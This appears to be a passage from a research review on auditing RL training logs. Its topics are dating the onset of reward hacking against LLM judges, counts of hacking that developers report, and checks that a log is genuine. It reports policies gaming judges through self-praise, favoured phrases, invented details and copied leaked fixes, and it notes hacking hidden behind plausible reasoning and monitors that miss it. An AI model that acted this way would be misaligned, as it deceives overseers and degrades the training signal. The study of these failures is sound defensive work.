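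The onset is the first iteration at which both the gap and prevalence, averaged over five iterations, reach their thresholds. Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so Wang and colleagues combined three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for prevalence (15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent), which gives 12 candidate onsets for each run. The most common one is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest form the reference interval. In the health run with favoured words, the onset was iteration 91 and the interval ran from 91 to 95. The three-part format spread more gradually, with an onset of 301 and an interval from 301 to 443.

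Both measures track the spread of the shortcut, so the onset marks when hacking became common, not when the answers got worse. People could also see the shortcuts, as five of the paper's authors labelled 120 answers without knowing which iteration they came from and agreed closely on whether the shortcut was absent, emerging or dominant.

Onsets ranged from iteration 68 to 478. Shortcuts spread sooner if they already tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this association over the first 60 iterations with an odds ratio, which is above 1 when a feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. The two features with ratios just above 1 had onsets at iterations 68 and 116. The two self-praise runs had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, with onsets at iterations 478 and 460 respectively. An auditor who read only the first 400 iterations of the self-praise runs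 would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

### How an agent searched the logs

Wang and colleagues then built an AI agent, RHDA, to find the onset from a log. The log contained the iteration, prompt, output, score and rubric. It left out the clean reward, the bonus and the type of bias. The agent could read any iteration, count text patterns and run its own Python code. It usually worked in this order:

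1. Contrast: it read outputs from early, middle and late iterations and looked for changes. In the health run with favoured words, late answers often closed by telling the user to "feel free" to ask more.
2. Hypothesis: it proposed that the judge rewarded this phrase.
3. Count: it measured how often the phrase occurred at several iterations.
4. Bisection: it found two iterations between which the phrase became common, looked between them, and kept narrowing the range. Halving a range of 600 iterations ten times is enough to reduce it to one.
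5. Check: it read high-scoring outputs around that point, then reported a date with its evidence. If no hypothesis had survived, it would have stopped without an alert.

In one trace of this run, the agent reported an onset at iteration 91, which matches the reference exactly. Self-praise has no fixed wording, so the agent relied more on reading than on counting to find it. In one trace, it still dated the onset of self-praise to iteration 480, which is within the reference interval.

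A search that skips the middle of a run can fail to find when the hacking began. During development, an agent using another model compared little more than the first and last iterations of a run in which hacking began at iteration 116. It recognised the hacking but dated it to iteration 631, the last one. Knowing the correct iteration lets a developer return to a checkpoint from before the hacking, and lets an auditor read the verdicts that first rewarded the shortcut.

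The main test compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and with two simple monitors that judged each iteration separately.

| Detector | Runs missed, of six | Total distance outside the reference intervals |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 11 iterations |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 80 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 0 | 86 |
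| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 0 | 224 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 0 | 329 |
| Monitor without scores | 3 | 172, over three runs |
| Monitor with scores | 3 | 255, over three runs |

The search procedure made a large difference. The same Qwen model missed the intervals by 11 iterations with RHDA and by 80 with Claude Code. Most of Claude Opus's error came from one run, where it mistook ordinary formatting for the shortcut 180 iterations too early.

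The comparison with the monitors is less clear because they had no way to compare iterations and also received only three outputs from each of 16 iterations. If 20 per cent of outputs contain a shortcut, three random outputs will include none about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The small sample may therefore explain some of the monitors' misses. A monitor cost about a third of a cent per log and RHDA about five cents, so an outsider could easily afford RHDA, the better method.

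### What the six runs leave open

Wang and colleagues tested the detectors only on runs with hacking. This comparison left out their two runs in which the policy never exploited the bias, so the false alarm rate is unknown. That is a serious gap for outsiders, who don't know beforehand whether anything is wrong. Almost any policy changes its style during training, so a detector that flagged every change in style as hacking would also have found all six cases.

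Each run had one planted bias that the policy could exploit with recognisable words or structure. A real judge may have several biases that interact, and some may concern the substance of an answer. The same group designed the biases and the agent, whose tools include checks for known kinds of shortcut.

The total of 11 iterations also makes RHDA look more accurate than it was. RHDA dated the three-part format 82 iterations after the reference onset, but this counted as correct because the interval was so wide. Its descriptions were sometimes wrong even when its dates were good. One version dated self-praise to within an iteration of the interval but called it a format template, so a developer who trusted that label would have fixed the wrong part of the judge.

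The policy wrote single answers and used no tools. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some evidence that readers can follow changes in longer rollouts too. It analyses more than 6,000 rollouts from a run in which agents learned the negotiation game Diplomacy. Model-written summaries and automatically extracted features revealed changes in behaviour without any analysis of the trained model. Many features were useful only in combination. But the study tracked behaviour in general and had no planted hack to measure success against.

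### How the judge affects the onset

Judges need no planted bias to be vulnerable. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Eight open-weight judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, rated whether each solution's final answer was correct without seeing a reference answer. Wang measured hacking with the fooled fraction:

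h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

F is again the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and F₀ is that share before training. h is 0 when F equals F₀ and 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. With the smaller policy and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, F rose from 0.265 to about 0.86, so h was about 0.81. The onset is the first iteration at which h reaches 0.5 in two consecutive windows of five iterations.

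Wang compared combinations of judge and policy chosen in advance, and in two pairs hacking began sooner where the judge was further ahead of the policy in ability, although some earlier work suggests that a larger gap should delay it. In the first pair, the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge had the larger gap, and hacking began after about 26 iterations, compared with about 90 for the larger policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge. In the second pair, hacking began after about 19 iterations with the larger gap and about 37 with the smaller one.

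These results are evidence against the gap as the main explanation, but they don't establish that the judge's own ability determines the pace. Wang tested only 12 combinations of judge and policy, with two to four runs each, and could not statistically separate the two explanations. The experiment also provides little evidence about judges weaker than their policies, because the only judge smaller than its policy solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

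The evidence is better on how far hacking goes. Wang measured a judge's ability by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction late in training was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but size was a poor guide across families. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the late fooled fraction was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. Even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

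Because hacking began so early, the first iterations are worth keeping for auditors. With the weaker judges, hacking was well under way by iteration 20 to 45, so a log that saved only every fiftieth iteration would have had almost nothing from before it began for comparison.

### What developers found in their own logs

Two developers have published counts of reward hacking during agent training. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training on coding, office, design and security tasks, with about 25,000 rollouts per iteration. Before training, a separate agent searched the coding environments for leaked solutions, and Xiaomi repeated the search and clean-up until no more were found. During training, a model grader compared attempts at the same coding task and gave zero reward to any attempt it confirmed had relied on an outside or leaked answer. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below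 2 per cent throughout.

In one of the company's examples, an agent had to fix a fault in pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. It installed a newer release of pytest and looked up the fix in the source code. A patch copied this way can pass the same tests as an honest repair, so a reader can tell them apart only from the record of the agent's actions.

The 2 per cent figure is hard to interpret. If it refers to all rollouts, an iteration could have included up to 500 confirmed hacks. The figure also comes from a run in which confirmed hacks received no reward, so it doesn't measure how often the policy would have hacked without that correction. The grader examined only groups in which some attempts passed and others failed. If all 16 attempts at a task had used a leaked solution, all might have passed, and the grader would not have compared them. Xiaomi's regular offline audits may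 have caught some of these cases.

The Accio Team's *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) reports four confirmed cases of reward hacking in 4,352 rollouts, or 0.09 per cent. The team audited its office agent, Occamy-1.0, in three stages. Programs searched for suspicious actions and unusual patterns, such as a high reward for very little work. A reviewer then assessed every rollout in context, and anything suspicious got a second review. Finally, the team compared the most serious cases with the raw tool calls and the grader's evidence.

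All four confirmed cases came from repeated attempts at one task. The Accio Team concludes that hacking at this scale arose mainly from faulty tasks and graders, not from strategic deception by the model. The concentration in one task supports the claim about faulty tasks and graders. But the team confirmed a case only when it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. It left cases with missing evidence as "unknown" and doesn't report how many of these there were. Four is therefore a minimum, and the count would exclude successful deception that left no such action in the record.

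Outsiders can't check either figure using the materials the two reports list as released. Xiaomi has published a running log of the training, task environments and its training framework. The Accio Team has published the model's weights, part of its training data and much of its training software. Neither list includes the audited rollouts or the auditors' labels. A reader could search Xiaomi's environments for remaining leaks, but could not recount the confirmed hacks. Readers also can't use the two rates to judge which model hacked less, because the tasks and the rules for confirming a case differed.

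### How much of the log a reader needs

A rising reward can mean either progress or hacking. In Haosen Wang's experiment, one judge accepted 57 per cent of the smaller policy's answers to new problems before training and 91 per cent at iteration 150. Over the same period, true accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent.

As with Verma's search agent, the separate parts of a score can be more informative than the total. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a policy trained to write biographies. Its total score looked high after training, but its detail score had risen from 0.30 to 0.96 while its correctness score had fallen from 0.23 to 0.11, because the policy had learned to invent dates, awards and institutions. The component scores show that something went wrong, but to see what the policy did, someone has to read the biographies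 and check some of the dates.

An agent's behavior can also change while its reward stays flat. In one of the Accio Team's runs, the reward stayed level for a long time while the agent's use of parallel tool calls varied substantially. That change was not hacking, but someone looking only at the reward curve would have missed it.

Tests of the final model may also fail to reveal hacking, especially if another model judges them. On Arena-Hard, a general chat test scored by a model, the policy that had learned self-praise on instruction tasks scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the policy trained with the clean reward. But the self-praising policy had the worst result on the separate test of instruction following.

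Several saved checkpoints are more useful than one, because a reader can give each the same prompts and compare the outputs. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses checkpoints to track the rate of hacking during training, and warns that widely spaced checkpoints can miss intermediate levels of reward. A reader who has checkpoints but no rollouts can still look for a shortcut, but can't see the judge's verdicts that rewarded it.

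| Material | What it would have missed in these studies |
|---|---|
| Average reward | Falling accuracy in the mathematics runs; invented details in the biographies |
| Final model and a general chat test | Most of the harm from self-praise |
| First and last iterations | The onset: the agent dated it to 631 instead of 116 |
| Three outputs from each of 16 iterations | Three of the six planted shortcuts |
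| All rollouts from a random tenth of the tasks | Probably the one Occamy task with confirmed hacks (a 90 per cent chance) |

The amount of text a reader needs therefore depends on how common the hacking is. If a shortcut spreads through most outputs, a few dozen full outputs from every iteration should be enough. If the hacks are rare and confined to a single task, like those in Occamy, the reader needs every rollout, or at least the complete index described earlier with the agent's actions added.

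The output is the hardest part to replace. RHDA worked without the judge's written reasons, although these might have helped it name the shortcut correctly. It could not have formed a hypothesis about "feel free" from hashes or scores. A developer who must keep the text private could instead publish warning signs for each iteration. Verma suggests tracking length, sudden increases in particular words, and the difference between the judge's scores and human ones. The developer could also count phrases at an auditor's request, but someone with access to the text must first suspect the right phrase.

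### Hacking that leaves no visible mark

The main objection to this kind of search is that a policy can hack without leaving a recognisable pattern. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) calls this implicit reward hacking, in which the model uses a shortcut but writes plausible reasoning that conceals it. On a true-or-false question, for example, the model can get the right answer without solving the problem and still give a plausible argument for it.

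The mathematics runs give good evidence that such hacking happens. In one problem, the policy had to find how many pictures three people drew in total. It correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the answer. Among 220 accepted answers chosen for close reading, the first error was most often a wrong plan (127 cases), followed by an arithmetic slip (54) or a misread quantity (28). In most combinations, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected. The accepted answers contained no phrase that a search like RHDA's could count.

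Reference answers still make these errors easy to find, because the reader can calculate F for each iteration and see the judge accept more and more wrong answers. Without reference answers, people can label a random sample from early and late iterations. A rise in F from 0.27 to 0.86 would be obvious from 50 wrong answers at each end of the run. Full text also makes it possible to correct scoring errors. In Wang's first runs, some policies stopped marking their final answers in the expected way, and the scoring program counted correct answers as wrong. Wang noticed this and used the saved rollouts to rescore all eight runs.

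Correct labels can mislead a reader in another way. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the policy's accuracy on its training rollouts rose at first, which looks like learning. Wang tested checkpoints from four of them and found that the policy had mostly become more consistent. Its random samples more often matched the answer it was already most likely to give, but that answer was not detectably more accurate. The test needed new answers from saved checkpoints, so a reader could not have found this from the log alone.

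A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether it is reward hacking. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained with a faulty reward wrote up to three times the permitted number of words, even though their reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit. On coding tasks, the reasoning sometimes shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Replacing a weak monitor with a stronger model improved detection only slightly. Counting the words would have revealed the overlong answers, so logs need to include the final output as well as the reasoning.

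Some detectors use more than the text. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one that reads the reward model's internal activity (*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*). Text logs don't contain this activity, and the provider of a commercial judge doesn't normally share it.

Cheating may be easier to catch in agents that use tools than in policies that only write, because many ways of cheating require an action, such as installing a package or opening a grading file. The hardest cases are open-ended answers where no action reveals the cheating and there is no reference answer. If a judge prefers confident medical advice that is subtly wrong, a reader may see only that the advice became more confident. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find such hacks without outside evaluation or human review. An auditor who finds no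 hacks should still have experts label high-scoring answers from the beginning and end of the run.

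## How can an outsider know that a log is complete and genuine?

The methods for finding reward hacking and a judge's errors all depend on the log being complete and genuine. But a developer could publish a false log deliberately or a faulty one by accident. An outsider can have four doubts about the log, and each needs its own checks.

| Doubt | Checks that address it |
|---|---|
| The developer left out whole runs | A plan published in advance, a register of all runs, the judge provider's invoices |
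| The developer left out rows | Row counts, and hashes published during the run |
| Someone altered rows | Recomputed rewards and advantages, hashes published during the run, recomputed token probabilities |
| A different model produced the rows | Recomputed probabilities for an open-weight model, a provider's signature for a commercial one |

Changing a small part of a log can hide why a model behaves as it does. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, the verdicts on twelve of 750 training questions determined whether a model refused 5 or 90 per cent of a whole category. Rollouts on those twelve questions would fill about 490 of the run's 30,720 rows, so someone could hide the cause of the damage by rewriting less than 2 per cent of the log.

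### Does the arithmetic add up?

The easiest checks require only the log and the configuration. If the shop's refund agent trained for 300 iterations, with 64 tasks per iteration and four rollouts per task, its log should have 76,800 rows, minus any listed in the drops manifest. If the log has 76,792 rows and the manifest lists no drops, eight rollouts are missing without explanation.

Zhu and Zhang account for every call by having their program count each attempt before making it. Their two original campaigns made 52,988 attempts, of which 52,574 received a response and 413 failed in transit. Something interrupted the remaining attempt, so it has no recorded outcome. Counting also exposes accidents, such as one day when two copies of their program wrote to the same directory and a test planned for 100 requests sent 285. Zhu and Zhang voided that day's results, kept the files and repeated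 the test.

Gozel describes runs of twelve rounds with eight programs each, so 18 full runs would contain 1,728 programs, but the records hold 1,642. Shorter control runs might explain the difference. A reader should look for an explanation before treating a mismatch like this as a sign of dishonesty.

A reader can also recompute the rewards from the verdicts, the advantages from the rewards and the published curve from the rows. Suppose the shop's developer wants to hide that the judge gave 0.9 to the late refund at iteration 212, and changes the score to 0.2. To keep the log consistent, the developer must also change the reward from 0.85 to 0.15, the refund's advantage from +1.73 to −1.73, and the advantages of the three correct refusals from −0.58 to +0.58. The average reward of the iteration's 256 rollouts falls by 0.0027. The developer must also edit the judge's written response, which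 ends with "Score: 0.9".

A careless forger would overlook one of these, but a short script could update them all, so consistent arithmetic is good evidence against accidental errors but only weak evidence against deliberate forgery.

### Append-only logs and hash chains

In an append-only log, the program adds lines at the end and never changes or removes earlier ones. A chain of hashes lets a reader check this afterwards:

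1. The program writes the first line and computes its hash, h₁.
2. It joins h₁ to the second line and hashes both together, which gives h₂.
3. It continues in the same way, so each hash covers the new line and the previous hash.
4. At the end, it stores the last hash.

If someone changes or deletes line 500, every hash from that point on changes. A reader who has the genuine last hash can recompute the chain and detect a change to any line.

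However, a developer who edits line 500 can recompute all the later hashes, probably within minutes for a 22 GB log, and publish an unbroken chain. A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash. The hashes will also match if the developer invented the rows before hashing them.

Zhu and Zhang's "audit chain" is a good example of careful logging for calls to a commercial judge. Their program writes one record before each call and another after it. The records contain the exact request, the raw response, a hash of each, the times, the number of retries and the provider's metadata. Failed calls stay in the log. An interrupted run may resume only if its log exactly matches the start of the planned list of requests. When the run ends, the program writes a manifest with the hash of every file and closes the directory to changes. Another program later hashes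 the files again and reports any difference. Zhu and Zhang keep the raw responses private but publish their hashes, so anyone who later gets access to the responses can confirm that they are the sealed files.

The description includes no link from one record to the next, so this is not strictly a hash chain. Until the program seals the directory, someone could change a record and its hash without leaving a trace.

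Hashes also protect only what the developer chose to hash. When Zhu and Zhang's software failed to pass on the instruction to turn reasoning off, the stored hashes could not reveal the failure because they covered the settings passed to a software library, not the bytes the library sent. Nineteen of their early runs relied on configuration files outside the run directories, and some of those files later changed. Zhu and Zhang treat all conclusions from these runs as exploratory.

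Hashes are much more useful if the developer publishes them during the run, either by posting the latest one after every iteration or by sending it to an auditor. Once the hash for iteration 212 is public, the developer can't rewrite the refund verdict unnoticed, even if customers discover the problem months later. All 300 hashes take less than 10 KB and reveal nothing about the log's content. The developer could still falsify rows before publishing each hash, but would have to do so without knowing how the run would end. Someone other than the developer must date the hashes, because the owner of a code repository can set the dates of its entries.

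### Runs that never appear

Even if a log is complete and genuine, an outsider can't tell from it what other runs the developer chose not to publish. Suppose a developer trains 20 agents with a change that has no effect, and tests each for improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The chance that at least one appears to improve is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. The developer could then publish only that agent's log.

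A plan published in advance makes it harder to leave out runs unnoticed. It should state the number of runs, their seeds, the tasks, the judge's prompt and the measure of success. If the plan lists five seeds and the developer publishes one log, readers can ask for the other four. Zhu and Zhang also keep a register of eleven exclusions, with the reason for each and a record of what happened to the data.

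Plans kept in the developer's own files are less convincing. Gozel fixed a threshold, a rule for admitting tasks and the expected direction of the effect before paying for any runs. She discloses that she wrote one expectation beforehand but committed it to the repository late. An outsider can't tell whether that expectation was written before or after the results, so a developer should give the plan to someone else before the run starts.

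A developer could still do secret trial runs and then register a plan based on the best one. Invoices can help expose this, because the judge's provider has little reason to hide how much the developer used. At 20,000 tokens per rollout, the shop's run would send the judge about 1.5 billion tokens. If the invoice for the same weeks lists 6 billion, the developer should explain the rest. With a self-hosted judge, a cloud company's bill for GPU time could serve the same purpose.

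### Recomputing the policy's tokens

If the developer releases checkpoints, a reader can test whether the policy could have written the logged text. The reader loads the checkpoint named in the row, feeds in the prompt and the logged tokens, and compares each token's computed log probability with the logged value. This takes a single pass, which is faster than generating the text again. Rounding prevents an exact match, so the reader first measures how much genuine runs differ on trusted machines and sets a tolerance. In the refund record, a logged value of −0.64 that comes out as −0.66 is unremarkable, but one that comes out as −6 needs an explanation.

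Checking each token's probability under the policy catches text that the policy would almost never write. But it could miss a forged refusal in the refund group. Three of the four rollouts in that group refused the refund, so if a forger replaced the fourth with another refusal, every token would look probable.

The sampling seed can expose such a replacement. Many inference programs pick a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so a verifier who knows it can work out which token the program should have picked. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measure how far the logged token t falls short of the verifier's choice v:

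δ = (score_v + T × noise_v) − (score_t + T × noise_t)

T is the temperature. δ is zero if the two tokens are the same, as they were over 98 per cent of the time, and small if rounding decided a near-tie.

In tests on three open-weight models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to expose a wrong seed or a model compressed to 4 bits. Subtler changes took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when the honest runs came from different types of GPU, but it could when the verifier used the same setup as the provider. The check adds no overhead to generation. Without the seed, a verifier can use the average log-probability instead, but this needs five to ten times as many samples to detect some faults, and a dishonest provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature.

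Karvonen and colleagues were looking for faulty or cheaper inference, not edited training logs. For their method to work on a log, the developer must fix the seeds in the advance plan. Otherwise a forger could try different seeds until the policy produced a harmless rollout, then log that rollout.

Another approach stores a fingerprint of the model's internal activity. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, compressed to 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the values and counts mismatches. Genuine runs on various GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatches out of 128, below the limit of 38. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 mismatches. The tests had no false alarms and no misses. For the shop's run, with 5,000 policy tokens per rollout, the fingerprints would add about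 3 GB to the 22 GB log.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning run that used TOPLOC to check rollouts from computers outside the developers' control. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generation. The validators could also check random samples. Workers did not know which rollouts would be checked, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

Auditing the developer is harder because the developer has the weights. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone with the model can write arbitrary text, run the model over it and obtain a perfect fingerprint. So the fingerprints are useful only if the developer committed to them before having a reason to edit the log. Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning updates are hard to detect, so their method may not distinguish iteration 212's checkpoint from iteration 213's.

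Exact comparison would remove the need for a tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, obtained identical bits from two standard inference programs when the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of work stayed the same, except with a kernel for some compressed models that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. Recording the batch size adds one integer per pass. *EigenAI* (2026) makes inference deterministic, so that people who re-execute a request can settle a dispute by checking whether the outputs are equal. If the training program is deterministic too, an auditor could also detect an edited verdict by repeating the updates between two checkpoints with the stored verdicts.

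### Did the named judge give the verdicts?

A reader can recompute the verdicts of an open-weight judge such as Qwen3.5-9B, which rejected "Rome". If a forger had altered all 490 or so rows about former states, a random sample of 200 verdicts would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one altered row.

A log identifies a commercial judge only by name, and that name can be wrong even if the developer is honest. Some researchers reach commercial models through resellers that don't disclose where they send the requests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code of 187 papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint test that compares answers with those of known models. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8 per cent through Google's interface and about 37 per cent through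 the resellers. Because a fingerprint test can be wrong, a failure suggests that the model was swapped but doesn't prove it. Developers should log the address that received each request as well as the model's name.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, provide a general test of which model an interface serves. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a rented endpoint really runs a certain Llama model. The reader sends 25 prompts, ten times each, to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the weights, and computes

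D = S(copy, copy) + S(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × S(copy, endpoint)

S is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt, measured by how many positions hold the same token. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and D is close to zero. To test whether D is larger than chance would explain, the reader repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sources and recomputes D.

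With this number of answers, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for changes such as compression or watermarking. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints, for less than a dollar per endpoint. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, only one or two of the 31 would be expected to be flagged by chance.

Later methods also look for endpoints that substitute a cheaper model on only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tries to estimate the share of such requests from the returned text alone. *API-TAIL* (2026) accepts an audit only if it wrongly flags each honest endpoint at most 10 per cent of the time. This standard is demanding because honest hosts run the same model in different ways. *KBF* (2026) compares 16 commercial endpoints with fingerprints recorded earlier. A developer could run one of these tests on the judge every week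 during training and add the results to the log.

All these tests need new answers from the endpoint, so they can't establish which model gave a particular verdict last October. An open-weight judge's weights remain available as a permanent reference, but outsiders don't have a closed model's weights. Resending the request doesn't reliably identify the model either, because commercial judges often answer identical requests differently, and another model might also have given the refund 0.9.

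While the snapshot is still available, a reader can test the log by resending several hundred requests and comparing the new verdicts with the logged ones. Gao and colleagues propose a similar comparison to detect changes in an interface over time. Resending requests could reveal that a much weaker model gave all the verdicts, but it would miss a dozen edited rows. A difference could also mean that the provider has changed the service since the run.

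### Signed responses and proofs

A provider could remove much of this doubt by signing its responses. It would use a secret key to compute a signature from the request, the response, the model's name and the time. Anyone could check the signature with the matching public key, even after the provider had withdrawn the model. Any edit to the verdict would invalidate the signature. If the signed text also included a running count, deleted verdicts would leave gaps in the count.

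Zhu and Zhang list the fields they recorded from four commercial providers, and none is a signature. That is limited evidence about the market, but a developer should not assume that a judge's provider offers signatures.

Even with a signature, the reader must still trust the provider about which model ran. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with proofs on a small sample of requests. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model, which fixes the weights without revealing them. An auditor then sends requests that look like any customer's, and afterwards asks the provider to prove that its answers stayed within normal rounding error of the committed model. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and the check detects only 1 per cent of the bad answers, about 3,000 audited requests would expose the provider with 95 per cent probability. The overhead is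 about 1 per cent because few requests need a proof.

Proving every verdict would be far too slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that running one inference and proving a sample of its steps took about 13.9 hours, although checking the proof took only 46 seconds and did not require the weights. At that speed, 76,800 verdicts would take one machine over 120 years. Secure hardware that certifies its own computations adds only about 20 per cent overhead, according to Guo and colleagues, but it ties the provider to particular chips.

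All of these schemes need the provider's cooperation. Without it, a developer could route the judge's calls through a server run by an auditor. If that server kept a hash of every request and response, the developer could not later drop or edit a verdict unnoticed.

### What remains a matter of trust

Suppose the developer writes a false verdict during the run, trains on it and logs it under the name of a commercial judge. The rewards would follow from the verdicts, the hashes would match, and repeating the updates would reproduce the reported weights. Only the provider or a witness to the call could contradict the log. A false tool result from a private database, or a false label attributed to a human reviewer, would be just as hard to detect.

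Readers must also trust that the developer did not hide other runs, since runs on a second account or a private cluster would not appear on the invoices readers receive. An embedded auditor could look for such runs, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

False verdicts of this kind would mislead readers more about the commercial judge, which never gave them, than about the agent. If repeating the updates with the logged verdicts reproduces the released weights, the agent was almost certainly trained on those verdicts, and a reader can still use them to find out why it learned to issue late refunds.
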